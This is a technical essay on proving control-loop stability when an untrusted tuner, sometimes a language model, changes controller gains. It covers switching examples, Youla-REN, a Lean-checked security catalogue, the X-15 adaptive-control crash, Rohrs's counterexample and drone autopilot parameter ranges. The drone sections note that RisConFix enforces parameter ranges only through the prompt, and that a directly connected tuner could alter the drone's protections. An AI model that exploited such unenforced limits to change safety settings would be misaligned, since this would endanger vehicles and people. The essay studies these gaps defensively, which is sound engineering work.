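No shared function exists for the turning matrix, because some turning speeds make it unstable. A function that changes with the setting can still prove that slow turning is safe. If $V = x^{\mathsf T}X(\theta)x$, the product rule adds a term to its rate of change:

$$\dot{V} = x^{\mathsf T}\left(A^{\mathsf T}X + XA + \dot{\theta}\,\frac{\partial X}{\partial \theta}\right)x.$$

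The extra term is the rate at which $V$ changes because its definition changes with the setting, so it is zero when the setting is constant. The term is proportional to $\dot{\theta}$, so if an interface keeps $\dot{\theta}$ between $-\nu$ and $\nu$, the designer only has to check the inequality at those two rates, for every $\theta$. The proof now depends on this rate limit, whereas a proof with a shared $X$ needs no limit.

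For the turning matrix with $a = 1.5$, let $z_1$ be the component of the state along the push direction $v$, and $z_2$ the component at a right angle to it, anticlockwise. The function

$$V = 1.4z_1^2 + 2z_1z_2 + 1.3z_2^2$$

turns with the setting, and it falls whenever the angle moves at 0.2 radians per second or less in either direction. The angle may reverse, stop and start within that limit. The best function of this kind reaches about 0.22. The limit of 0.2 is about fifty times the one from the slow-variation theorem, and not far below the 0.29 at which steady clockwise turning becomes unstable.

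A linear parameter-varying system is a linear system whose matrices depend on a changing parameter. Control engineers have methods for such systems that search for the controller and its certificate together. Bernhardsson and Åström summarise a 1995 method by Apkarian and Gahinet that does this with matrix inequalities and also bounds how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances. They label its condition "Sufficient, not necessary". The method assumes that the plant and the controller depend on the same measured parameter. If an untrusted model supplies the controller's value, it can differ from the plant's true value, and then the proof no longer applies. The designer would have to treat the two as separate parameters, as Gießler and colleagues do with their gains.

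The extra term can also help. In one version of their controller, Gießler and colleagues adjust the gains to reduce a cost that, up to a constant, is also the Lyapunov function. The change in the gains then never raises $V$, and for a constant plant the loop is stable however fast the gains change. An interface can apply the same idea to an untrusted tuner by rejecting any jump that would raise $V$. With the functions $V_1 = x_1^2 + 16x_2^2$ and $V_2 = 16x_1^2 + x_2^2$ from the two-gain example, it would allow a jump from $K_1$ to $K_2$ only when $|x_1| \le |x_2|$. After one step with $K_1$ from (0, 1), the state is (2, 0.5), so the interface rejects $K_2$. The ratio of $x_1$ to $x_2$ rises by 4 at every further step, so the interface keeps rejecting $K_2$ and the state decays to zero. This rule needs an accurate measurement of the state, and it can block the tuner's changes indefinitely.

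### How long to hold each gain

A dwell time needs no measurement of the state. In the two-gain example, holding $K_1$ for $n$ steps multiplies the state by

$$A_1^n = 0.5^n\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4n \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor $0.5^n$ eventually outweighs the growth of $4n$. Since $A_2$ is the mirror image of $A_1$, holding $K_2$ has the same effect with the coordinates swapped. The largest possible growth in one hold, and the long-run growth when the two gains alternate, are as follows:

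| Steps held | Largest growth in one hold | Growth per cycle of two holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.004 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A hold of four steps is slightly too short. The state grows by 0.8% in every cycle of eight steps and takes about 700 steps to double, so the system would look stable in a short trial. Five steps are enough, because the state ends each hold at no more than 63% of its length at the start. Longer holds shrink it further. The tuner may therefore choose settings in any order and hold each one for any number of steps from five up, and the state still goes to zero, although it can more than double in length during a hold before it shrinks.

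For larger systems, Lyapunov functions give a dwell time without powers of matrices. In this example, either function falls to at most 65.5% of its value in each step with its own gain, and a change of gain raises the relevant function by at most a factor of 16. The hold must be long enough for the decay to cancel that factor:

$$0.655^n \times 16 < 1,$$

which requires seven steps. These functions prove a slightly longer hold than the system needs, as Lyapunov arguments often do.

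The permitted set contains only the two gains. If the tuner could also request the unstable gain halfway between them, a longer hold would give the state more time to grow. A dwell time also delays useful corrections, because a controller that has just received a poor gain must keep it until the hold ends.

### A base controller plus a free part

The Youla parameterisation instead gives the tuner a part of the controller that cannot destabilise the loop. The designer starts with a base controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer, which is a running model that predicts the next measurement. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. A learned system $Q$ turns the innovation into a correction, which is added to the base controller's command.

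For a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)$ with measurement $y = Cx$, the observer and the command are

$$\hat{x}(k+1) = A\hat{x}(k) + Bu(k) + L\bigl(y(k) - C\hat{x}(k)\bigr), \qquad u = -K\hat{x} + Q(y - C\hat{x}),$$

where $w$ is a disturbance and $L$ determines how strongly the observer corrects itself. The designer chooses $K$ and $L$ so that $A - BK$ and $A - LC$ are both stable. Subtracting the observer from the plant gives the equation for the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

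$$e(k+1) = (A - LC)\,e(k) + w(k).$$

The command cancels because the plant and observer both receive it. The surprise $Ce$ therefore depends on the disturbance and the initial error but not on $Q$. The disturbance affects the surprise, which passes through $Q$ into the plant, and nothing feeds back to $Q$. A chain of stable systems without a loop is stable, so the whole system is stable for any stable $Q$.

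A one-dimensional plant shows the difference from an ordinary learned correction. Let $x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$, with $w$ at most 0.1 in size. The base command $u = -1.5x$ makes the state halve at each step. If a learned model adds a correction $gx$, the factor becomes $0.5 + g$, and any constant $g$ above 0.5 destabilises the loop. Suppose instead that the model multiplies the surprise by $q$. The surprise is the state minus its predicted value, which equals the previous disturbance, so

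$$x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) + q\,w(k-1).$$

The number $q$ never multiplies the state. If the interface keeps $q$ between −3 and 3, the state stays within 0.8 of zero in the long run, even if the tuner changes $q$ at every step.

For a linear plant, the approach also excludes no stabilising linear controller, because each one has this form with some stable $Q$. To build that $Q$, the designer combines a copy of the desired controller with the observer and makes $Q$ output the difference between the desired controller's command and the base command.

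### Youla-REN and its benchmarks

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear plants and neural networks. It uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) as $Q$. A REN is a type of network with memory that is stable by construction for any values of its weights, so ordinary gradient training can search over the weights without a separate stability check.

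The theorems use a strong notion of stability with two parts. In a contracting system, two runs with the same inputs converge exponentially, wherever they start. In a Lipschitz system, a small change in the inputs causes at most a proportional change in the outputs. The theorems assume that the observer and the loop with the base controller both have these two properties. The observer must also reproduce the plant exactly when there are no disturbances and both start from the same state, and the functions involved must be reasonably smooth. If the plant is linear or the controller measures the plant's whole state, any contracting and Lipschitz $Q$ then gives a contracting and Lipschitz loop, and every controller that achieves such a loop has this form.

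For nonlinear plants with partial measurements, Barbara and colleagues show by counterexample that the strong guarantee can fail. Their plant contains the absolute value of the state, so subtracting the observer no longer cancels the command. With a steep $Q$ and a constant disturbance, two runs from different starting points settle into different paths. Both paths stay bounded because the size of the disturbance limits the surprise for any $Q$. In general, the runs stay within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance, and they converge when there is no disturbance.

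Three simulated tasks compare this design with learned controllers that lack the guarantee:

- A nonlinear plant whose cost rewards small commands and ignores stability. The cheapest policy is to do nothing, which leaves the plant unstable. Youla-REN cut the cost well below the base controller's and kept the loop stable, without any reward for stability.
- A well-known linear problem whose optimal controller is very close to instability. The researchers trained on runs of 100 seconds. The comparison controllers used the same kind of network but fed it raw measurements. Versions taken after 1,500 and 4,000 training epochs looked stable over the training period and diverged in longer tests. Youla-REN stayed stable in long tests throughout training.
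- A pole balanced on a cart, with a pole mass anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. A long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design, added to the base controller, was unstable for light poles and in runs six times the training length. Youla-REN was stable over the whole range and nearly matched a time-invariant linear controller designed for the known mass.

In the third task, the observer's model is wrong for most pole masses, so the command affects the surprises. The researchers therefore had to limit how strongly $Q$ can amplify its input. They used the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability when the amplification around a loop is below 1. They could allow a stronger correction than in the version with raw measurements, because the command affects the surprises much less than it affects the measurements.

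If the one-dimensional plant's true factor is 2.1 but the observer's model uses 2, the surprise contains a tenth of the previous state. The loop is then stable for a constant $q$ only between −10 and 4. Setting $q = 1000$, which was stable with a perfect model, now makes the state diverge. If the interface keeps $q$ within ±3, the loop remains stable however $q$ changes.

### When the free part changes during operation

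Training normally changes the weights of $Q$ between runs, and the REN's guarantee holds for any fixed weights. A tuner that changes them during a run could make $Q$ unstable. For instance, if $Q$ alternated between $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the two-gain example to update its internal memory, the correction could grow without limit after a single surprise.

$Q$ must stay stable under every permitted sequence of its own settings. With an exact linear model, this condition is also sufficient, because the surprises do not depend on $Q$. The problem is much easier than the original one because $Q$ is software and contains no unknown plant. For example, the designer can require every permitted update to shrink the memory vector to at most 0.9 times its previous length before the new surprise enters, and can bound the input and output weights. The length of the memory vector is then a Lyapunov function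 shared by all the settings. If the model is inexact, the small-gain bound must also hold for the changing $Q$.

Another option is to cap the size of the correction. In the one-dimensional example with an exact model, a correction of at most 1 keeps the state within 2.2 of zero in the long run, no matter what produces the correction. The cap keeps the state bounded but doesn't guarantee that it returns to rest.

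*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, proposes a similar argument for parameters. It treats the model's parameter error as a disturbance and uses input-to-state stability to conclude that a bounded error keeps the state bounded. This works if the loop is input-to-state stable with respect to the parameter error itself. But an error in a gain multiplies the state, so its effect grows with the state. In the two-gain example, the state diverges even though the wrong gain differs from the right one by a fixed amount.

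### Plants with only a local controller

Many robots have no base controller that works from every starting state. Engineers typically approximate the robot by a linear model near the desired position and design a linear controller for that model. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) shows that such a controller is a sufficient base. The plant is $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, and the controller measures the whole state. It adds the output of an internal system to the linear command. The internal system is exponentially stable near rest and, like $Q$, reacts to the error of a running model. Any such combination makes the resting point locally exponentially stable, and every smooth controller with that property has this form.

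Furieri also multiplies the learned correction by a matrix $D$ that never lengthens a vector. This matrix may depend on outside information and may change at any time, so it is a suitable parameter for an untrusted tuner to set. The proof uses no property of $D$ except its bound, so one Lyapunov function covers every sequence of matrices the tuner might choose.

The weights of the internal system could also be adjustable. Furieri proves stability for constant weights, but the suggested network updates each memory entry separately and makes every entry decay at no less than a fixed rate. Changing the weights cannot pass growth from one entry to another the way $K_1$ and $K_2$ do, and the squared length of the memory is a shared Lyapunov function. The proof therefore extends to weights that change during operation if they stay within fixed bounds.

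The guarantee holds only within some region around rest, and the theorem does not give the region's size. A disturbance or a badly chosen initial memory could put the system outside it. In a simulated test, a cart had to move a balanced pendulum past two obstacles. Furieri trained three types of controller with about 7,300 parameters each, from five random initialisations. The design with the guarantee reached a lower loss in fewer episodes. An ordinary network added to the linear controller failed in one run because of instability, and its loss rose sharply in two others. The starting positions were all close together, and a penalty kept the pendulum away from the obstacles, without a proof that it would avoid them.

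### A catalogue of security settings checked in Lean

A recent certificate of this kind covers a language model that configures security software. In *Stable Agentic Control*, Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026) consider a security team that must set the detection and response policies on a company's computers during an attack. Conventional programs calculate the best response to the attacker, update estimates of the attacker's position and analyse the attack graph, a map of the routes an intruder could take through the network. The interface to these programs restricts the language model to selecting from a finite catalogue of actions.

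The protection comes from a composite Lyapunov function for the mathematical model of attacker and defender. A finite catalogue of individually safe entries would not be enough, as the two-gain example shows. Prinos and colleagues use the function to certify that the defender can steer the modelled system, can infer its state although the two sides see different data, and can keep the effect of an intelligent attacker bounded, in the sense of input-to-state stability. Two corollaries extend the certificate to every controller that selects from the defender's catalogue and every adversary that selects from the attacker's. The result therefore doesn't depend on which language model makes the choices or how good those choices are.

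The researchers checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and left no step as an unproved placeholder. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, explain that in such a check, a small core program compares the certificate with formal definitions of the system and of stability. This rules out errors in the derivation, but it cannot show that the definitions describe a real network. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which uses Lean for a different set of security guarantees, explicitly separates the correctness of the proof from the accuracy of the model, and states that results about the model carry over to a deployed system only under additional assumptions.

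The evidence linking the security catalogue to real networks is empirical. Prinos and colleagues tested their claims on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises, and the claims held with a margin on all of them. To apply the result to a live network, an operator has to assume that the graph contains the routes an intruder could use, that each catalogue entry has its modelled effect, and that the attacker has no moves outside the attacker's catalogue. An attacker exploiting an unknown software flaw could violate the first and last assumptions at once.

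The experiments also separate stability from performance. On recorded data from paired attacks and defences, Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simple greedy rule. The result was identical in 40 runs at four levels of randomness, which suggests that the tools and the catalogue left the model little room to vary. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse defences in another 40 runs but never left the catalogue. An enforced interface should keep any model within the catalogue, so those runs mainly test whether the enforcement works.

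## Adaptive flight control: the X-15 accident and Rohrs's counterexample

If engineers know the rule that picks the settings, a proof only has to cover the sequences that rule can produce. In adaptive control, a fixed formula called the adaptation law changes the controller's gains while the plant runs, so engineers can analyse the plant, controller and adaptation law as one system. An adaptation law is far more predictable than a neural network, but it can still make the control loop unstable. Adaptive gain changes contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967, and in the early 1980s four control theorists showed that even adaptation laws with stability proofs could fail when the plant differed slightly from the one assumed in the proof.

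### How the MH-96 set its gains

The X-15 was a research aircraft that flew from dense air to above 350,000 feet (107 km), where the air was so thin that its tail surfaces had almost no effect. A control gain that suits thin air is far too high in dense air. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third, the X-15-3, carried the Honeywell MH-96, a flight control system that set the gains automatically.

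NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the design. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and the controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain to move the tail surfaces. The designers wanted this gain as high as possible at all times, just below the critical value at which the loop starts to oscillate. A circuit called the gain changer searched for that value. It filtered the control signal to isolate the frequency at which oscillation would begin, measured the amplitude there and compared it with a fixed threshold. In the notation of Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, it computed

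$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set},$$

where $\delta_{ad}$ is the control signal, $G_f$ the filter and $k_{set}$ the threshold. The circuit lowered the gain when $y$ was positive and raised it when $y$ was negative.

The method needed neither airspeed measurements nor accurate aerodynamic data. In 65 flights, the system had only two lasting failures. Pilots rated it about as good as fixed gains in dense air and clearly better at high altitude and during re-entry.

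But the amplitude at one frequency is an imperfect measure of how close a loop is to instability. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe errors in both directions. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some of the filtered frequency, so they pushed the gain below the critical value. Large, slow signals drove the electronics to their limits, which kept the filter from detecting any oscillation, and the gain then rose past the critical value. The resulting oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, and then sustained itself, which engineers call a limit cycle. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a limit cycle in pitch could leave the pilot without roll control. NASA reports two flights on which this happened briefly.

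### Flight 3-65-97

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 towards a planned altitude of 250,000 feet. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc a minute after release from the carrier aircraft. The arcing disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes.

The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 used its own average gain as the sign that they were needed, switching them on when it reached 90% and off when it fell to 60%. Thompson and Welsh found that these automatic rockets were off for most of the flight outside the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

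The aircraft's heading drifted. Shortly after peak altitude, Adams switched to a second stick that fired a separate set of rockets directly. He apparently misread his attitude display, which he had put into a rarely used mode, and turned the aircraft further off course. At about 240,000 feet it was flying sideways and entered a spin.

The X-15 came out of the spin after three turns, upside down near 120,000 feet. By then the large rotation rates and Adams's large commands had masked the oscillation signal, and every gain had risen to its maximum. The air was thickening quickly, so the pitch gain needed to fall, but it stayed high. Seven seconds after the recovery, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Neither Adams nor the controller could then damp the aircraft's motion. It broke up 17 seconds later, killing Adams. *A Comprehensive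 Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### What the gain changer contributed

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident, and they blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Instead, controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good.

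The role of disorientation is less clear. The official investigation named vertigo as a contributing factor, as Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and they emphasise the confusing display and the extreme workload. This does not rule out disorientation in the last minute before the spin, when the wrong turn happened.

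The limit on how fast the tail surfaces could move turned an unstable loop into a sustained oscillation. Thompson and Welsh say that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented it. But the oscillation began because the gain was too high for the flight condition. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillation, which they think switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented.

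The gain changer contributed to the accident first by setting the gain too low, which disabled the rockets, and later by setting it too high, which led to the break-up. Limiting how fast the gain can change protects a scheduled loop, but it would not have helped in the dive, where the gain needed to fall quickly.

Dydek and colleagues tested a different explanation by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96, with the electrical fault represented as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and spun, and the controller's gains went into a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not recover from the spin. The simulation shows that such a fault could have caused a similar crash, but it is weaker evidence about the actual one because Thompson and Welsh describe noise acting mainly on the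 gain changer, not a weakened surface.

### What the proofs around 1980 assumed

The MH-96 had no stability proof. In the 1970s theorists developed adaptation laws with stability proofs, mostly for model-reference adaptive control. In this method, a reference model computes how the plant should respond, and the adaptation law adjusts the gains until the plant responds that way.

A first-order example contains the main idea. The plant is $\dot y = -y + 2u$, the reference model is $\dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$, and the controller computes $u = k_r r - ky$, where $r$ is the command. The plant matches the model exactly when $k = 1$ and $k_r = 1.5$, but the designer does not know the plant's coefficients and so cannot calculate these values. With the error $e = y - y_m$, the adaptation law is

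$$\dot k = ey, \qquad \dot k_r = -er.$$

The proof uses a Lyapunov function that includes the gains as well as the error:

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + (k-1)^2 + (k_r-1.5)^2, \qquad \dot V = -3e^2.$$

The terms with unknown gains cancel, so $V$ never rises. Both gains therefore stay bounded, and the error goes to zero from any starting point for any bounded command. The gains need not reach 1 and 1.5.

By about 1980 theorists had proved similar results for linear plants of higher order. The standard assumptions were that the designer knew an upper bound on the plant's order, the sign of its response to a command, and its exact relative degree (the number of integrations between command and output). The proofs also assumed no disturbances and no unstable internal motion hidden from the output.

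In the example, the loop is stable for every constant $k$ above −0.5, and raising $k$ only makes it faster, so the theorem puts no upper limit on the gain.

### How Rohrs and colleagues broke the conclusion

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, asked what happens when the plant only nearly satisfies these assumptions. Their best-known example takes the plant and reference model above and adds fast dynamics that the designer has left out:

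$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The variable $s$ is the usual shorthand for differentiation. The second factor passes slow signals unchanged, and its own transients die out about 15 times as fast as the plant's, so many engineers would ignore it. But with it, the loop's eigenvalues are the roots of

$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k,$$

and the Routh–Hurwitz test gives stability only for $k$ below 17.03. The adaptation law contains no such limit.

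A constant sensor error is enough to push the gain past it. Suppose the command is zero and the sensor reads too high by a constant $d$. The reference model's output is zero, so $e = y$ and $\dot k = y^2$, which means the gain can never decrease. The measured output settles near $d/(1+2k)$, which shrinks as $k$ grows but never reaches zero. With $d = 1$ and $k$ starting at 1, the gain reaches 17.03 after about two hours. In that time the measured error falls from 0.33 to 0.03, so the loop appears to be improving until it begins to oscillate. The oscillation increases $y^2$, so the gain rises faster.

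Rohrs and colleagues found that a sinusoidal disturbance at any frequency can have this effect. They traced the effect to parts of the adaptive system that can turn a bounded signal into an unbounded one, which they call infinite-gain operators. In the sensor example, integrating $y^2$ does this.

A command can also make the gains drift, at particular frequencies. At 16.1 radians per second, the true plant's output moves exactly opposite to the command. The adaptation law responds to the mismatch by raising $k_r$, which makes the opposing motion larger. For a sine-wave command of amplitude 1 and slow adaptation, the output has amplitude $a = k_r/(17.03 - k)$, and the average drifts are

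$$\dot k \approx \tfrac12 a(a + 0.034), \qquad \dot k_r \approx \tfrac12(a + 0.034).$$

Both rates are positive for every stable $k$ and positive $k_r$. At the ideal gains, $k$ rises by only 0.006 per second and $k_r$ by 0.064, but both rise faster as $k$ approaches 17.03.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The theorem requires the correct relative degree, and the designer assumed one when the true value is three. It also excludes disturbances. With the sensor error, even the first-order plant gives

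$$\dot V = -3y^2 + yd,$$

which is positive whenever $y$ lies between zero and $d/3$. The output enters that range as soon as $k$ exceeds 1, and from then on $V$ rises without limit. On the first-order plant the growing gain does not destabilise the loop, but the neglected fast dynamics make it dangerous.

### Was the example contrived?

The paper caused years of argument. Its journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), appeared with an editor's note about the discussion and a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

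Some critics called the example contrived because the reference model responds well only up to about 3 radians per second, and the system was never meant to follow a strong command at 16.1 radians per second. That objection is fair for the sine-wave command, but the sensor example needs no unusual command, only a constant sensor error, which real sensors have. The problem also affected other algorithms. Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, examined a wide class that included self-tuning controllers and discrete-time versions.

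### Four repairs

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. In the sensor example, the law becomes $\dot k = y_\Delta\,y$, where $y_\Delta$ is the part of $y$ beyond a threshold $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is at least a third of the largest possible sensor error, and $y_\Delta$ replaces $y$ in $V$, then $V$ again never increases on the first-order plant. The gain stays bounded, and the error eventually shrinks to the size of the dead zone. The designer has to know a bound on the disturbance and give up accuracy finer than $\Delta$.

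Leakage needs no such bound. It adds a term that pulls the gain toward zero, as in $\dot k = y^2 - \sigma k$, and on the first-order plant it keeps the gain bounded for every bounded disturbance. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $d = 1$, the gain settles at about 2.6. But the bound on the gain grows with the disturbance, and a sensor error above about 14.5 would take the gain past 17.03. Leakage also acts when there is no disturbance. If the plant is unstable without control, a quiet period can lower the gain below the value that stabilises the plant, and the output then grows in a burst until adaptation restores the gain.

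Projection keeps the gains inside a bounded set by cancelling any update that would take them out. If the set is convex (without dents or holes) and contains the ideal gains, projection never raises $V$, so the original proof still works for the ideal plant. For the true plant, safety depends on which set is chosen. Every constant gain from 0 to 16 is stable, but that does not guarantee stability when the gain varies. The circle criterion, a standard test for loops with arbitrarily varying gains, proves that Rohrs's plant is stable if $k$ stays between 0 and 6.3. A single Lyapunov function covers every $k$ in that range, so the loop is stable however a tuner varies $k$ within it. If the upper limit is between 6.3 and 17.03, the test is inconclusive.

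Decades after Rohrs's counterexample, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smoother form of projection makes adaptation robust to neglected dynamics for linear plants whose whole state is measured. Unlike earlier results, theirs does not restrict the plant's starting state. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes finding practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem that had been open since the early 1980s.

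Persistent excitation changes the command instead of the law. If the command varies enough to reveal every unknown gain, the gains of the ideal system converge exponentially to their correct values, and this convergence survives sufficiently small disturbances and modelling errors. For two gains, one sine wave is enough. Its frequency matters, however, because the law fits the plant to the reference model at the frequencies it receives. With a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, Rohrs's plant matches the model when

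$$k = \frac{548 + 28\omega^2}{458}.$$

This gives 1.3 at 1 radian per second, 5.1 at 8, and 17.03 at 16.1. The last value is the stability limit. Excitation helps only at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate.

### The limit that the proof leaves out

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, also used the later theory to design a replacement for the MH-96. It adds an adaptive correction to a base controller with scheduled gains, and it does not adapt to errors caused by saturated actuators. In the simulation in which the MH-96 failed, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated failure cannot support so broad a claim. The design, as they describe it, also allows for a limit on how far the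 control surfaces move, whereas the limit in the accident was on how fast they move.

Every physical loop has fast dynamics that a simple model omits, and these usually set an upper limit on the gain and the bandwidth (the range of frequencies to which the loop responds). On the X-15, the limit came from the actuators and changed with air density. The MH-96 tried to find the limit by detecting oscillation, but failed when other signals masked the oscillation. The 1980 proofs analysed the adaptation law in full, but they also depended on the gain staying below a limit that was not among their assumptions. An untrusted tuner has no adaptation law to analyse, so the interface has to enforce the limit, and the designer has to calculate it from a model that includes the fast dynamics.

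## Drone autopilots: documented parameter ranges that contain unstable settings

Restricting an untrusted tuner to the documented range of each parameter, a common safeguard, does not guarantee that a drone stays stable. Researchers have flown thousands of settings from within the public ranges of open-source autopilots, mostly in simulation, and many of those settings made the drone unstable.

*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuner that relies on documented ranges. A language model resets the parameters of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, during flight. A monitor checks whether the drone strays more than 10 metres from its route, loses thrust, stops moving or crashes. If so, it sends the model the current values and the official ranges, instructs it to stay inside them, and uploads its answer. The system repaired 97% of 1,421 bad settings with a DeepSeek model and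 82% with a Qwen model, in at most five attempts each.

These are good results for a repair tool, but only the prompt enforces the ranges, and the published algorithm uploads the answer without checking it. A range check would not be enough either, since the researchers note that some combinations of recommended values destabilise the drone.

### Who sets the ranges, and who checks them

ArduPilot and PX4, the two leading open-source autopilots, run on the drone's onboard computer. *RVFuzzer* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) counted 247 adjustable control parameters in ArduPilot, including controller gains, speed limits and sensor corrections. Operators can change many of them by radio during flight. According to the documentation for MAVLink, the protocol both autopilots use, a ground station doesn't need to know in advance which parameters a drone has. Minimum and maximum values are optional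 information for the operator.

ArduPilot's *Adding a New Parameter to Copter* tells the developer who adds a parameter to write its range in a comment beside the definition. Ground-station software reads the comment to advise the user and limit what the user can enter. The compiler ignores comments, so the flight code contains no such limit unless a developer also programs one. PX4's *Parameter Reference* likewise lists minimum, maximum and default values generated from the source code.

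Documented ranges can be wrong. RCnorm reported in *SOAR_POLAR_K does not accept a value over 0.500* that a glider parameter's default of 25.6 was far outside its documented range of 0 to 0.5. Another user pointed out that the ground station's "Force Save" button would override the limit, and a developer later corrected the range to 20–400.

ArduPilot's *Getting and Setting Parameters* explains that the autopilot ignores new values that are infinite or not numbers, and rejects changes to read-only parameters. Version 4.7 added an explicit error message for the sender. Some parameters have built-in limits, but a reply in the ArduPilot forum thread *Enforcing valid values of configuration parameters* says that checking every range is not worth the memory it would take, and that some users need values outside the usual ranges.

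A tuner connected directly to the drone bypasses the ground station's warnings and may also be able to change the drone's protections. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) notes that the adjustable parameters include limits on motor commands and the thresholds for rejecting bad sensor readings.

### A box around a region that is not a box

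If every range is sensible and the firmware enforces all of them, the permitted settings form a box, because each parameter's range is independent of the others. The stable settings rarely form a box, because the safe values of one gain depend on the other gains.

A loop with two gains is enough to show this. A vehicle moves along a line against drag, and $x$ is its distance from the target position:

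$$\ddot{x} + 2\dot{x} = u, \qquad u = -k_p x - k_i \int x\,dt.$$

Substituting the command and differentiating once gives

$$\dddot{x} + 2\ddot{x} + k_p\dot{x} + k_i x = 0.$$

On the boundary between decay and growth, the vehicle oscillates with constant amplitude, so $x = \cos\omega t$ must solve this equation. The sine terms cancel only if $\omega^2 = k_p$, and the cosine terms only if $k_i = 2\omega^2$. The boundary is therefore $k_i = 2k_p$, and the loop is stable when both gains are positive and

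$$k_i < 2k_p.$$

Suppose the documentation allows $k_p$ from 1 to 5, with a default of 3, and $k_i$ from 0.5 to 4, with a default of 1. An engineer who varies one gain at a time and leaves the other at its default will find no unstable settings, because every $k_i$ below 6 is stable when $k_p = 3$, and every $k_p$ above 0.5 is stable when $k_i = 1$. Three of the four corners of the box of allowed settings are also stable. At the fourth, where $k_p = 1$ and $k_i = 4$, the vehicle swings back and forth about its target, and the swings double in size every 4.4 seconds. The unstable settings form a triangle at this corner that covers a fourteenth of the box.

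A smaller box avoids the triangle if its largest $k_i$ is less than twice its smallest $k_p$. The largest such box inside the original one raises the minimum $k_p$ to just above 2, which excludes 19% of the stable settings. An interface that instead checks whether $k_i < 2k_p$ excludes no stable settings.

The order of updates also matters. MAVLink sets parameters one at a time, so a tuner that changes several parameters passes through mixtures of the old and new settings. One answer from the language model in RisConFix changed 15 parameters. Even with two gains, the order can affect stability. Moving from $k_p = 1$, $k_i = 1$ to $k_p = 5$, $k_i = 4$ is safe if $k_p$ changes first, but if $k_i$ changes first, the loop is unstable until the second message arrives. A short delay does little harm, but a lost message would leave the drone at the unstable setting $k_p = 1$, $k_i = 4$.

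Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, state the corresponding condition for all three gains of a PID controller:

$$(k_p + a_1)(k_d + a_2) > k_i,$$

where $k_d$ is the derivative gain and $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe the vehicle. The two-gain loop is the case $k_d = 0$, $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 2$. With three gains the boundary is a curved surface, and its position depends on constants that differ between drones. A single published table for all drones cannot follow it.

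### RVFuzzer: searching one range at a time

Kim and colleagues built RVFuzzer to find parameter values that an autopilot accepts even though they destabilise the vehicle. They tested ArduPilot 3.5 and PX4 1.8, each flying a simulated 3DR IRIS+ quadcopter around a course with sharp turns. ArduPilot ran in its own simulator and PX4 in Gazebo, a general robot simulator.

Unstable flight does not crash the software, so the researchers needed another sign of failure. They measured the average gap between the state that a controller was aiming for, $r$, and the observed state, $x$, over a stretch of flight of length $w$:

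$$\frac{1}{w}\int_t^{t+w} |r(s) - x(s)|\,ds.$$

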